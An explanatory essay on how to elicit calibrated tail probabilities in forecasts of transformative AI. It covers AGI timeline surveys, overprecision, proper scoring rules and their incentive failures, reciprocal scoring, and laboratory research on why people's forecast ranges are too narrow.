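# Eliciting honest tail probabilities in forecasts of transformative AI

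## What tail probabilities are and why AI forecasts depend on them

Forecasts of transformative AI estimate when artificial intelligence will change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and how large its effects will be. Governments, companies and research funders use them to decide what to prepare for. Forecasters have no earlier case to consult, so nearly all of these forecasts depend partly on human judgement. A careful forecaster spreads probability over many possible dates or sizes instead of naming one. A tail probability is the share given to outcomes far from the middle, such as arrival within two or three years, no arrival this century, or economic growth several times faster than rich countries are used to.

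People are bad at judging tail probabilities. When psychologists ask for a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time, most people give one that is too narrow. If AI forecasters do the same, their forecasts leave too little probability for very early, very late and very large outcomes, which are often the ones that matter most to planners.

### A timeline as a curve

A complete timeline forecast is a cumulative distribution, a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the event has happened by then. The curve starts near zero and never falls. The year in which it crosses 50% is the median. Other quantiles work the same way, so the 10% quantile is the year by which the event has a 10% chance of having happened. The early tail is the probability that the event comes much sooner than the median, and the late tail is the probability that it comes much later. If the event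 might not happen within the period that the question covers, the curve levels off below 100%, and the remaining probability is the never mass.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI experts and "superforecasters" (generalists with unusually good forecasting records). The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The event to forecast was that more than half of the panelists would agree such a system exists.

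The median expert gave an 80% chance of that happening before 2100. The follow-up question about dates assumed it would happen, so each probability has to be multiplied by 0.8 to get an unconditional timeline.

| Date | Probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Probability without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| By 2100 | 100% | 80% |
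| After 2100 or never | none | 20% |

The headline median of 2050 therefore depends on the assumption. Without it, the curve crosses 50% in the late 2050s, if it climbs evenly between 2050 and 2065. These products are approximate, because they combine the medians of separate answers and perhaps no single panelist holds all of them. They also leave out the far tails, since they don't show how much of the 20% before 2039 falls before 2030, and the last row combines arrival in 2110 with no arrival ever. An older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), separated late arrival from no arrival by letting respondents pick any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never".

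### The size of the effects

A forecast of impact has the same form, with a quantity such as economic growth in place of the date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in mid-2026 the median expert on its panel expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. Those economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades. An economy growing at 5% a year doubles in about 14 years, and one growing at 10% doubles in about seven, so a planner who reads only the median prepares for much slower growth than one who also considers the tail. The forecast also depends on the assumption of rapid progress. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, where the main question did not make that assumption, the median respondent in every group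 expected US growth of 2.5% a year.

The panel also rated AI on a scale of technological importance, where the upper tail is close to the definition of transformative AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts on average gave a 24% chance that AI will rank with agriculture by 2040, and an 11% chance that it will rank with the rise of humans. The total of 35% seems high next to a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the gap may arise because the 35% is an average, which a few high answers can raise, while the 20% comes from medians. A forecaster could also expect enormous effects from AI that falls short of the panel's bar for AGI.

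### Where the forecasts come from

Surveys put the same questions to many AI researchers. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), collected answers from 2,778 of them in October 2023. Panels question a chosen group of people repeatedly, which shows when they change their minds. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus let anyone post and revise a probability on a question with a written rule for deciding the answer. Metaculus's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND. Quantitative models turn assumptions about computing power and the speed of research into a distribution of dates.

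These sources differ so much that the middle of one forecast can lie in the early tail of another. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, runs one of the models. Its milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. In August 2026 the group's most bullish member gave this a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that by November every author thought it likely to arrive in 2027. The panel used a different milestone, but anyone who accepted its curve in the spring would have considered 2027 a very early outcome. The group's forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, which excludes part of the late tail.

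### Calibration and honesty

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For ranges, the usual measure is the hit rate, the share of intervals that contain the true value. The philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern call a person's 90% intervals calibrated if 90% of them contain the truth, overprecise if fewer do and underprecise if more do. They pose four sample questions, such as the population of the United Kingdom, and bet that the reader will miss at least one. A single miss is only weak evidence of overprecision, because a perfectly calibrated person giving 90% intervals for four unrelated questions would miss at least one about 34% of the time.

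Calibration can be measured only over many forecasts, which is a serious problem for forecasting AGI. The arrival of AGI is a one-time event with no resolved cases. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody therefore has a track record of predicting it, and that a good record on short-term questions does not guarantee a good forecast of AGI.

Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish it from two other kinds of overconfidence: overrating one's own performance and wrongly ranking oneself above others. Overprecision also differs from optimism about technology. A forecaster who insists that transformative AI will arrive between 2070 and 2090 may be just as overprecise as one who insists on 2027 to 2029.

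An honest tail probability is both sincere, meaning that the forecaster reports what they believe, and calibrated, meaning that outcomes given a stated probability happen about that often. People can be sincere and still badly calibrated. When the decision researchers Alpert and Raiffa saw how seldom their subjects' intervals contained the true value, they pleaded, "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles! Be honest with yourselves!" (fractiles are quantiles). The plea implies that overconfident people refuse to admit ignorance. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) quote it in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, but conclude from three experiments that their participants knew their knowledge was poor and did not know how to turn that into a wider distribution. If they are right, telling forecasters to be honest will not improve their calibration much by itself.

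### How far off a stated tail can be

Suppose a forecaster's 90% intervals contain the truth only half the time, roughly the rate found in experiments with factual questions. Suppose also that errors follow a bell curve, with misses split evenly above and below the intervals.

In a bell curve, the central 90% lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, and the central 50% lies within 0.674. The forecaster's interval extends 1.645 of their stated standard deviations to each side. Since it contains the true value half the time, that distance must equal 0.674 true standard deviations. The true standard deviation is therefore 1.645 / 0.674, or about 2.44, times the stated one.

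A stated tail of 1% begins 2.33 stated standard deviations from the middle. The true standard deviation is 2.44 times the stated one, so that point is 0.95 true standard deviations from the middle, and about 17% of a bell curve lies beyond it. In general, the corrected probability for a stated tail p is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / 2.44), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The last column repeats the calculation for a milder case, in which 70% of the intervals contain the truth and the true spread is 1.59 times the stated one.

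| Stated tail | Real tail at a 50% hit rate | Real tail is larger by a factor of | Real tail at a 70% hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 39% | 1.6 | 34% |
| 10% | 30% | 3 | 21% |
| 5% | 25% | 5 | 15% |
| 1% | 17% | 17 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 100 | 2.6% |

The distortion grows with distance from the median, which does not move. A tail the forecaster puts at one in four is off by a factor of less than two, but an outcome the forecaster puts at one in a thousand happens one time in ten.

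The 25% figure depends only on the hit rate and the even split, because half of the outcomes miss the interval and half of those misses fall on each side. The figures further out also assume that errors follow a bell curve. Without that assumption, the true probability of a stated 1% tail could be anything from zero to 25%. If very large errors are more common than a bell curve allows, forecasts understate the far tails by more than the table shows. The distribution of AGI arrival dates is lopsided, because AGI cannot arrive in the past but can arrive centuries later than expected. The figures still hold if errors follow a bell curve on another scale, such as the logarithm of the years remaining, because changing the scale doesn't change the probability beyond each point.

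The assumption that misses split evenly between early and late is the least reliable one for AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected slower progress than occurred. In the extreme case, where every miss is early, a stated early tail of 5% is really 50% and the late tail is empty, so widening both sides of the interval equally would be the wrong correction.

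### Which decisions rest on which tail

The case for preparing for early AGI depends on the early tail of the forecast. A programme that costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if AGI came within three years breaks even when the chance of that is 5%. A planner who accepts a stated 1% will turn it down, and one who corrects the figure to 17% will fund it, though both may agree on the median. Sarma and colleagues argue that security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because it is far worse for a government to be caught unprepared by a dangerous capability than to build testing capacity too soon. They also acknowledge the objections that money spent on speculative dangers is unavailable for present ones, that early rules can entrench large firms, and that an appeal to catastrophic tails can justify almost any spending. The strength of these objections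 depends a good deal on the size of the tail.

The late tail matters for long-term investments such as power stations, pension funds and medical education. People plan these over thirty or forty years, and AGI would disrupt those plans less if it came late or never. Someone who treats "2050" as a date will overlook the 40% chance, on the panel's figures, that AGI comes after 2065 or never.

The upper tail of impact matters most to insurers and regulators. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. An insurer that held reserves only for the median would run short in the years with the highest claims. Regulators face a similar problem with the pace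 of AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median chance of 20% that six years of AI progress will soon be compressed into two, while superforecasters gave a median of 8%.

Some decisions don't require an exact tail probability. Sarma and colleagues recommend investments that keep their value no matter when AGI arrives, such as technical expertise in government. They compare AI planning to defence planning, where officials prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on the odds. But someone still has to decide which contingencies are plausible and how much to spend on each.

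### Too narrow, yet too high

People can make their ranges too narrow and still overstate the probability of a rare event when asked for it directly. Moore and Healy report that 90% intervals contain the right answer less than half the time, but they also cite studies in which people overestimate low-probability risks, such as being injured in a terrorist attack or dying within the coming year. Those studies are evidence against simply raising small stated probabilities, as the table of corrections suggests.

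Some AI forecasts ask for tail probabilities directly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. For the period to 2030, the median expert said 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If that 1% is too low in the way that tail probabilities are when people set their ranges too narrowly, the real figure could be nearer 17%. If it is an overestimate, like people's answers about terrorism, the real figure is below 1%.

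In *Wide of the Mark*, Moore, Carter and Yang (2015) asked people about random events with known odds and found that their distributions were wider than the real ones. Soll and colleagues explain how a distribution can be wider than reality and still too narrow. It should cover both aleatory uncertainty, which comes from variation or chance in the world, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Someone guessing the commute of a random worker in Philadelphia should allow for the differences between workers, then add more for not knowing what those differences are. People add something for their ignorance, but too little. There is no record of past AGI arrivals, so ignorance accounts for most of the uncertainty, and this explanation predicts ranges that are too narrow. It does not obviously explain why people overstate the risk of a terrorist attack. A forecaster who names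 the year with a 10% chance of AGI may therefore make a different mistake from one who states the probability of AGI by 2030, even if both start from the same beliefs.

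## Scoring theory and the reward for an honest tail

Forecasting contests try to get honest probabilities by rewarding them. A scoring rule takes a stated probability and an outcome and returns a number, which organisers use to rank or pay forecasters. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the idea back to at least 1952.

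A proper scoring rule encourages forecasters to report what they believe, but it doesn't ensure that their beliefs are well calibrated. Forecasters with overprecise beliefs still expect the best score from reporting them, and they discover their mistake only after enough outcomes have come in, which can take a very long time in the tails.

### Three scores

All the scores below are losses, so lower is better. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is q expects a loss of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster controls only the second term, and it vanishes when p equals q. (Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.)

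The logarithmic score for a reported probability p is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, measured in nats. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but reports p adds q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) to their expected loss. Anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite loss, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1.

The interval score applies to a central range from l to u that should hold a share 1 − α of the probability. The loss is the width, u − l, plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome misses the range. For a 90% range, α is 0.1 and the multiplier is 20. A forecaster who gives 2030 to 2060 for AGI loses 30 points if it arrives within the range and 230 if it arrives in 2070. Moving the upper end a year later always adds one point for width, but removes 20 points of penalty if the outcome lies beyond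 it. The move therefore lowers the expected loss as long as the forecaster sees more than a one in 20 chance of a later outcome. The best upper end is the year after which the forecaster honestly believes 5% of the probability remains.

This score penalizes narrow ranges heavily. If errors follow a bell curve, an honest 90% range has an average loss of 4.1 standard deviations, while a range that contains the true value only half the time has an average loss of 7.3.

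For a whole cumulative distribution, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier score at every possible threshold.

### The price of a tenfold understatement

Suppose the true chance of AGI within two years is 1% and a forecaster reports 0.1%.

| Outcome | Brier loss, report of 1% | Brier loss, report of 0.1% | Log loss, report of 1% | Log loss, report of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
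| Event happens (1 time in 100) | 0.9801 | 0.9980 | 4.605 | 6.908 |
| No event (99 times in 100) | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.0101 | 0.0010 |
| Expected loss | 0.009900 | 0.009981 | 0.0560 | 0.0701 |

The understatement adds about 0.00008 to the expected Brier loss and about 0.014 nats to the expected log loss. At $100 per Brier point, the forecaster loses less than a cent. Reporting 50% for an event with a 60% chance adds 0.01 to the expected Brier loss, over 120 times as much, so a forecaster scored by Brier should use a spare hour on the middle of the distribution. Under the log score, that error adds 0.020 nats, only 1.4 times as much as the error in the tail.

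The Brier and log scores differ because they weight decisions differently. Gneiting and Raftery describe a theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish that expresses a proper score for a yes-or-no event as a weighted sum of losses from simple decisions. Each decision has a threshold probability above which acting is the better choice. Reporting 0.1% instead of 1% harms only decisions with thresholds between those figures, such as whether to take a cheap precaution against early AGI. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and that band is less than a hundredth of the range. The log score weights a threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 0.5% counts about 50 times as much as one of 50%.

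Even the log score gives feedback too rarely for most people to learn from it. The forecaster who understates gets the better score 99 times in 100. Over 50 unrelated questions of this kind, there is a 61% chance that none of the events happens, and then the forecaster who understates does better on both scores.

An organiser needs hundreds of resolved questions to tell 1% from 0.1%. If the true chance is 1%, 299 independent questions give a 95% chance of at least one event. But if the true chance is 0.1%, they still give a 26% chance of at least one, so a single event proves little. Keeping both kinds of error below 5% takes about 630 questions, if the organiser concludes that 1% is right when three or more events occur. Questions about AI share causes, such as the supply of chips, so they are not independent and the real number is higher.

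### Four ways the incentive fails

These figures assume that forecasters receive their score whatever happens, but nobody can receive one after human extinction. If organisers can score a forecast only when the catastrophe doesn't happen, the expected Brier loss is (1 − q)p² and the expected log loss is −(1 − q) ln(1 − p). Both are smallest at p = 0, whatever the forecaster believes.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives a formula that covers milder cases. If an organiser multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the forecaster's best report is their true distribution multiplied by that weight and rescaled. For a yes-or-no event that the forecaster believes has probability q, with weight w on "yes" and 1 on "no", the best report is wq / (wq + 1 − q). Someone who believes the probability is 1%, but sees only a one-in-ten chance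 of collecting payment after the event, would maximise their expected reward by reporting about 0.1%. Even without a catastrophe, w would also fall below one if transformative AI made a cash prize less valuable.

Long waits cause a separate problem. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, consider tournaments badly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $100 due in 2065 is worth about $15 in 2026. Discounting reduces the reward for effort but doesn't change the best report if payment comes on the same date whatever the outcome. Often the dates differ, because a question on whether AGI will arrive by 2050 can resolve "yes" in 2030 but can resolve "no" only in 2050. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance, all of it around 2030, and discounts at 5%. Payment after a "yes" comes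 20 years sooner than after a "no", so the best report is 23%. Paying everyone in 2050 removes the bias but lengthens the wait. A panel vote like the Forecasting Research Institute's settles what counts as a "yes", but the question still can't resolve "no" before 2050.

Contests that pay only the top rank can eliminate honest answers. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 10% chance, and they compete for a $100 prize that tied winners share. If all ten report 10%, each expects $10, but one who reports 9% instead has a 90% chance of winning the whole prize. One stable outcome is for nine people to report zero and one to report 100%, because each then expects $10 and nobody gains by changing their report. A person who honestly reported 10% would lose to those reporting zero if the event didn't happen and to the one reporting 100% if it did. Luck matters less with more questions,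 but a contestant who has fallen behind still has reason to gamble on an unlikely outcome.

Reputation can easily outweigh the score. Suppose a researcher believes the probability is 1% but expects colleagues to think less of them for saying so instead of 0.1%. At $100 per Brier point, 0.1% becomes the better choice if avoiding the embarrassment is worth just a cent to them. Fear of blame can also push forecasts upward. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter over the lack of a warning. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015, but a seismologist who followed the case would have learned that missing a disaster can have far worse consequences for a forecaster than raising a false alarm.

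### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch and colleagues use L'Aquila to illustrate what they call the forecaster's dilemma. If people examine forecasts only after a catastrophe, forecasters do best by always predicting one. In the weighting formula, 100% is the best report if the organiser gives no weight to outcomes without a catastrophe.

They showed the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each partly predictable. One forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it. An "extremist" knew the same but added 2.5 to every forecast, though the outcomes had a standard deviation of only 1. Over all the outcomes, the good forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Over the largest 5% alone, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 against the good forecaster's 2.12. In similar simulations where outcomes were easy to predict, the good forecaster did better on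 the extremes too. The dilemma is therefore worst where outcomes are hard to predict, as they surely are in AGI forecasting.

The same reversal occurred with real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model with the best overall scores did worse than a simple baseline when only the most extreme tenth or so of quarters counted.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that when extreme outcomes are chosen in hindsight, even a calibrated forecaster appears to have under-predicted them. A journalist who asks who predicted a year of startling AI progress will tend to conclude that careful forecasters were too low and habitual enthusiasts were about right, whatever their records in other years. Lerch and colleagues recommend including every forecast in the evaluation. Evaluators can also safely sort cases by what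 forecasters said, but not by what happened.

### What scores cannot reveal about tails

Even when every forecast is counted, a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved this for any proper score in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*. Their proof mixes a small share of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true one. As that share shrinks, the expected score approaches the best possible, but far enough out the heavier tail still dominates the mixture.

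Suppose that economic growth under advanced AI really follows a bell curve, but a forecaster puts 99.9% of the probability on that curve and 0.1% on a fat tail that shrinks so slowly that its average is infinite. The forecaster's expected growth rate is then infinite, yet the expected log loss is worse by no more than about 0.001 nats. Leaving out a small fat tail that really exists can bring an equally small penalty under the CRPS, where the expected penalty is the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative curve and the true one.

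Under the theorem, a strictly proper score still gives the true forecast the best expected score, but by a margin so small that no number of questions fixed in advance is sure to reveal it. The theorem concerns only the far end of the tail, so a proper score can still reward an honest probability of AGI by 2030, or an honest estimate of the growth rate that has a 1% chance of being exceeded.

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) proves that using several scores together doesn't solve the problem. It proposes checking the tail directly, for both occurrence and severity. For occurrence, the number of outcomes above a high threshold should match the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it. The severity check is whether the outcomes above the threshold are distributed as the forecasts implied.

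They applied the check to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations. Two statistical methods of correcting the raw forecasts had almost the same CRPS. The one with the thinner tail scored about 1% better, even though it badly understated extreme rainfall. The other was much more reliable for extremes, though formal tests found some fault with it at particular thresholds. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) likewise warns that machine-learning forecasts with close scores can have different tails.

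Repairing the tail can damage the rest of a forecast. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, penalised models of British wind speeds for miscalibrated tails during training. Forecasts of extreme winds became more reliable, but overall calibration got worse. A model that could represent the true distribution would avoid this trade-off, because with enough data, training it on any strictly proper score would recover that distribution. Weather forecasters can use past extremes to diagnose which problem they have. The rainfall study had roughly 400 observations above its highest threshold, but AGI forecasters have no past arrivals to check against.

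### Scoring people against each other

Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing people with strong track records into independent groups and paying each person for coming close to the other group's median. Forecasters can be paid within days, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could collect after the event.

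The method relies on forecasters settling on the most accurate answer, which *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes as a stable Schelling point, meaning one that people converge on without communicating. Other answers can also be Schelling points. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win only if they agree. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all do serious modelling and say 500 million. The low-effort answers fail if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will do the careful work regardless, and if all believe that such work leads to the same answer.

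In an experiment, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, about four weeks ahead. One group competed on accuracy, another competed on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group was entered in a lottery. The median forecasts of the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group's. On a measure using five percentiles from each person, the group matching the panel did slightly worse than the group competing on accuracy.

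That measure provides little information about tails, because it adds up the squared distance of each percentile from the outcome. In the paper's own example, someone gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees as their percentiles, and the temperature turns out to be 75. Their score is 1,125. Someone who answered 80 five times, in effect claiming certainty, would have scored 125. Gneiting and Raftery show that a score of this form is improper, since the best report is a single point. The experiment also paid only the top five in each group, so participants faced the incentives of a rank contest.

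For tails, the main worry is shared error. If everyone sets ranges too narrow, a forecaster matches the other group by setting a narrow range too. Someone with an unusual reason to expect early AGI scores better by leaving it out if the other group hasn't heard it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. That should work better for facts than for arguments that most people hear and reject. Squared distance also keeps the reward flat in the tail, since the penalty for answering 0.1% when the other group's median is 1% is the same 0.00008 as before.

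Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, is more favorable to minority views. Respondents choose an answer and predict what share of the others will choose each one. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its typical predicted share, and respondents get additional points for accurate predictions. Suppose 30% of researchers say that AGI by 2030 has at least a 5% chance, when everyone predicted that 20% would. Their answer scores ln(30/20), or 0.41, while the other answer scores ln(70/80), or −0.13. Respondents expect to score best by answering honestly because people who hold a view tend to think it more common than others do, so they expect their own answer to be more common than predicted.

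The argument assumes many respondents with the same prior beliefs, which is doubtful for AI researchers. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest. The method is best suited to countering reputational pressure. It does not correct overprecision, because a respondent who sincerely believes a range that is too narrow already gives the answer the method rewards.

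### Heavier weights and shorter questions

Organisers could instead give the tail more weight in the score. Weighting extreme outcomes more heavily would recreate the forecaster's dilemma, so proper tail-weighted scores weight thresholds instead. The threshold-weighted CRPS adds up the Brier score only at thresholds in the region of interest, whatever the outcome. When Lerch and colleagues rescored their simulation this way, the good forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575, where lower is better.

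Weighting the tail more heavily works poorly when the record is short. If no outcome passes the threshold, the score depends only on how much probability each forecaster put beyond it, and the forecaster who put the least there scores best. Lerch and colleagues drew samples of 100 outcomes from a fat-tailed distribution and compared a thin-tailed forecast with one closer to the truth. As they raised the threshold, tests based on weighted scores increasingly favoured the thin tail. A heavier weight can raise the reward for an honest tail from less than a cent to enough to justify an hour's thought, but it can't make up for a lack of extreme events in the record.

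Short-run proxy questions provide outcomes to score. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 different questions to separate consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones, but that figure concerns general accuracy. An organiser who found 70 unrelated one-year questions every year, each with a chance near 1%, would need nine years to reach the 630 needed for a 1% tail. Good proxies for long-run outcomes are also hard to find. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* acknowledges that the gains from better forecasting may reach only one to five years ahead, but argues that even those gains could save a great many lives.

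Short-run questions are much better at revealing when a forecaster's ranges are too narrow. Thirteen unrelated questions are enough to distinguish 90% intervals that contain the truth 90% of the time from ones that contain it only half the time, with both error rates below 5%. An organiser could then widen the forecaster's range for AGI by whatever factor the short-run ranges needed. This widening is enough only if the forecaster is no more overprecise about 2050 than about next year. Deriving a 1% tail from the widened range also requires an assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

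## Laboratory experiments on why intervals are too narrow

To correct forecasters' ranges, an organiser has to know how much to widen them and whether the same factor works for both the middle of a distribution and its tails. Psychologists have collected evidence on this since the late 1960s by asking people for ranges around quantities that the experimenters could check. Most found that the ranges were too narrow, but they disagree about why, and some doubt that the ranges reveal a bias at all. The cause matters for AI forecasts because a better question would remove some causes but not others.

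### The first measurements

Much of the later research builds on Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1982), which circulated as a draft from 1969. Their subjects were mostly Harvard Business School students who knew the basics of decision analysis. The students gave quantiles for quantities such as the share of respondents who preferred bourbon to Scotch.

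One subgroup gave 1% and 99% quantiles, so only 2% of the true values should have fallen outside their ranges, but 46% did. Another subgroup gave 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles, and 40% of the true values fell outside, 200 times the intended rate. Students who gave the "minimum possible" and "maximum possible" values missed 47% of the time. The miss rates were so similar that the students seem to have given much the same ranges whichever extremes they were asked for.

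Alpert and Raiffa then gave more groups detailed feedback on ten quantities, urged them to set their extreme estimates further apart, and asked about ten more quantities. The last column of the table below uses the same bell-curve calculation that gave a factor of 2.44 for 90% ranges with a 50% hit rate.

| Group | Range requested | Share containing the truth | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|
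| Before feedback | 50% | 33% | 1.6 times |
| Before feedback | 98% | 61% | 2.7 times |
| After feedback | 50% | 44% | 1.2 times |
| After feedback | 98% | 77% | 1.9 times |
| First experiment, no feedback | 98% | 54% | 3.1 times |
| First experiment, no feedback | 99.8% | 60% | 3.7 times |

The same people's ranges needed to be widened by different factors in the middle and the tails. Before feedback, widening every range by a factor of 1.6 would have corrected the 50% ranges but left about 17% of true values outside the 98% ranges. After feedback, the 50% ranges were nearly wide enough, but the 98% ranges still missed the true value more than ten times as often as they should have. A correction that an organiser derives from the middle of people's forecasts is therefore likely to be too small for a 1% tail. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges*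 (2025) quotes Jon Baron, who expects no mathematical correction to work consistently but thinks some psychological interventions might help a lot.

Other researchers soon got similar results, and Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed this literature in *Calibration of probabilities* (1982). Hession and McCarthy urged 37 graduate students to check that their 50% ranges held half of the probability. Most of the students who adjusted a range after the check made it narrower, and 47% of true values fell outside their 98% ranges. Brown gave 31 people extensive historical data with each question, including quarterly figures for the consumer price index going back eight years. Even so, 42% of true values fell outside their 98% ranges. For 11 of the 14 questions, they would have had no misses if they had copied the historical minimum and maximum.

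### Ranges that ignore the confidence level

Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, found that people give ranges of about the same width whatever confidence level the experimenter requests. Dorst and Mandelkern's *The case for overconfidence is overstated* describes one such experiment, in which the 99% ranges were not measurably wider than the 75% ranges. Taken literally, these answers leave almost no room for the 24% of the probability that should fall outside the 75% range but inside the 99% range.

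People don't seem to believe these ranges either. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* reports that Teigen and Jørgensen's participants gave 90% ranges for facts such as the population of Spain, then predicted that the ranges would be right far less often, for example half the time. Dorst and Mandelkern describe another experiment in which people gave ten 90% ranges and on average expected six to be right. If so, a forecaster can state a 5% tail while believing the outcome is likelier than that, and will say so when asked a different question. The stated tail then fails the first test of honesty, sincerity, even if the forecaster didn't mean to mislead.

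Budescu and Du (2007) had people forecast stock prices and found their 90% ranges too narrow, their 70% ranges about right and their 50% ranges too wide. Someone who gives roughly a 70% range whatever level is requested would produce this pattern. Professional auditors in a 1982 study showed a milder version. Their 50% and 80% ranges contained the truth too often, while their 98% ranges contained it 93% of the time. So a panel of AI forecasters could do well on its 50% ranges and still leave far too little probability in the tails.

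These results also conflict with Moore and Healy's claim that changing the question alters the degree of overprecision but doesn't produce underprecision. The claim may hold for 90% ranges, but not for all ranges.

Moore and Healy make a more persuasive case for separating overprecision from overestimation and overplacement. Many experiments offered two answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and asked how sure people were of their choice. Being too sure of an answer then means both overestimating one's performance and being too certain of one's knowledge, so the experiment can't separate the two. A ten-question quiz can separate them. A student who expected to score 5 but scored 2 might sensibly guess 3 or 4 after the quiz, before seeing the result, because it felt hard but that feeling is unreliable. The guess is an overestimate, but it involves no overprecision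 if the student's range of possible scores is wide enough. On hard quizzes people also tend to rank themselves below others, because they know even less about how the others did. An AI researcher can therefore be modest about how they compare with other forecasters and still give ranges that are much too narrow.

### Best guesses and small samples

An early explanation for narrow ranges was anchoring: people start from a best guess and don't move far enough from it in either direction. If so, people should give narrower ranges when they state their middle estimates first. Selvidge tested this in the 1970s by varying the order of the questions. When people gave the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles first, 8% of true values fell outside their 98% ranges. When they gave the extremes first, 16% did. This is the opposite of what anchoring predicts, although people might privately form a best guess first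 whatever the order of the questions.

Hansson, Juslin and Winman propose in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* that someone asked about the population of a country recalls a few similar countries and treats that small sample as representative. Small samples usually leave out the extremes. If a person recalls n cases at random and reports the lowest and highest as the range, a new case from the same population falls inside with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 50% for three cases, 60% for four and 90% for 19.

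Proportions don't have this problem. If 30% of countries have more than 20 million people, then on average 30% of a random sample will too, however small the sample. The theory therefore predicts that people will do much better when they judge the probability of a range they are given. Winman, Hansson and Juslin confirmed this in two experiments in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004). Overconfidence almost disappeared when people evaluated ranges instead of producing them.

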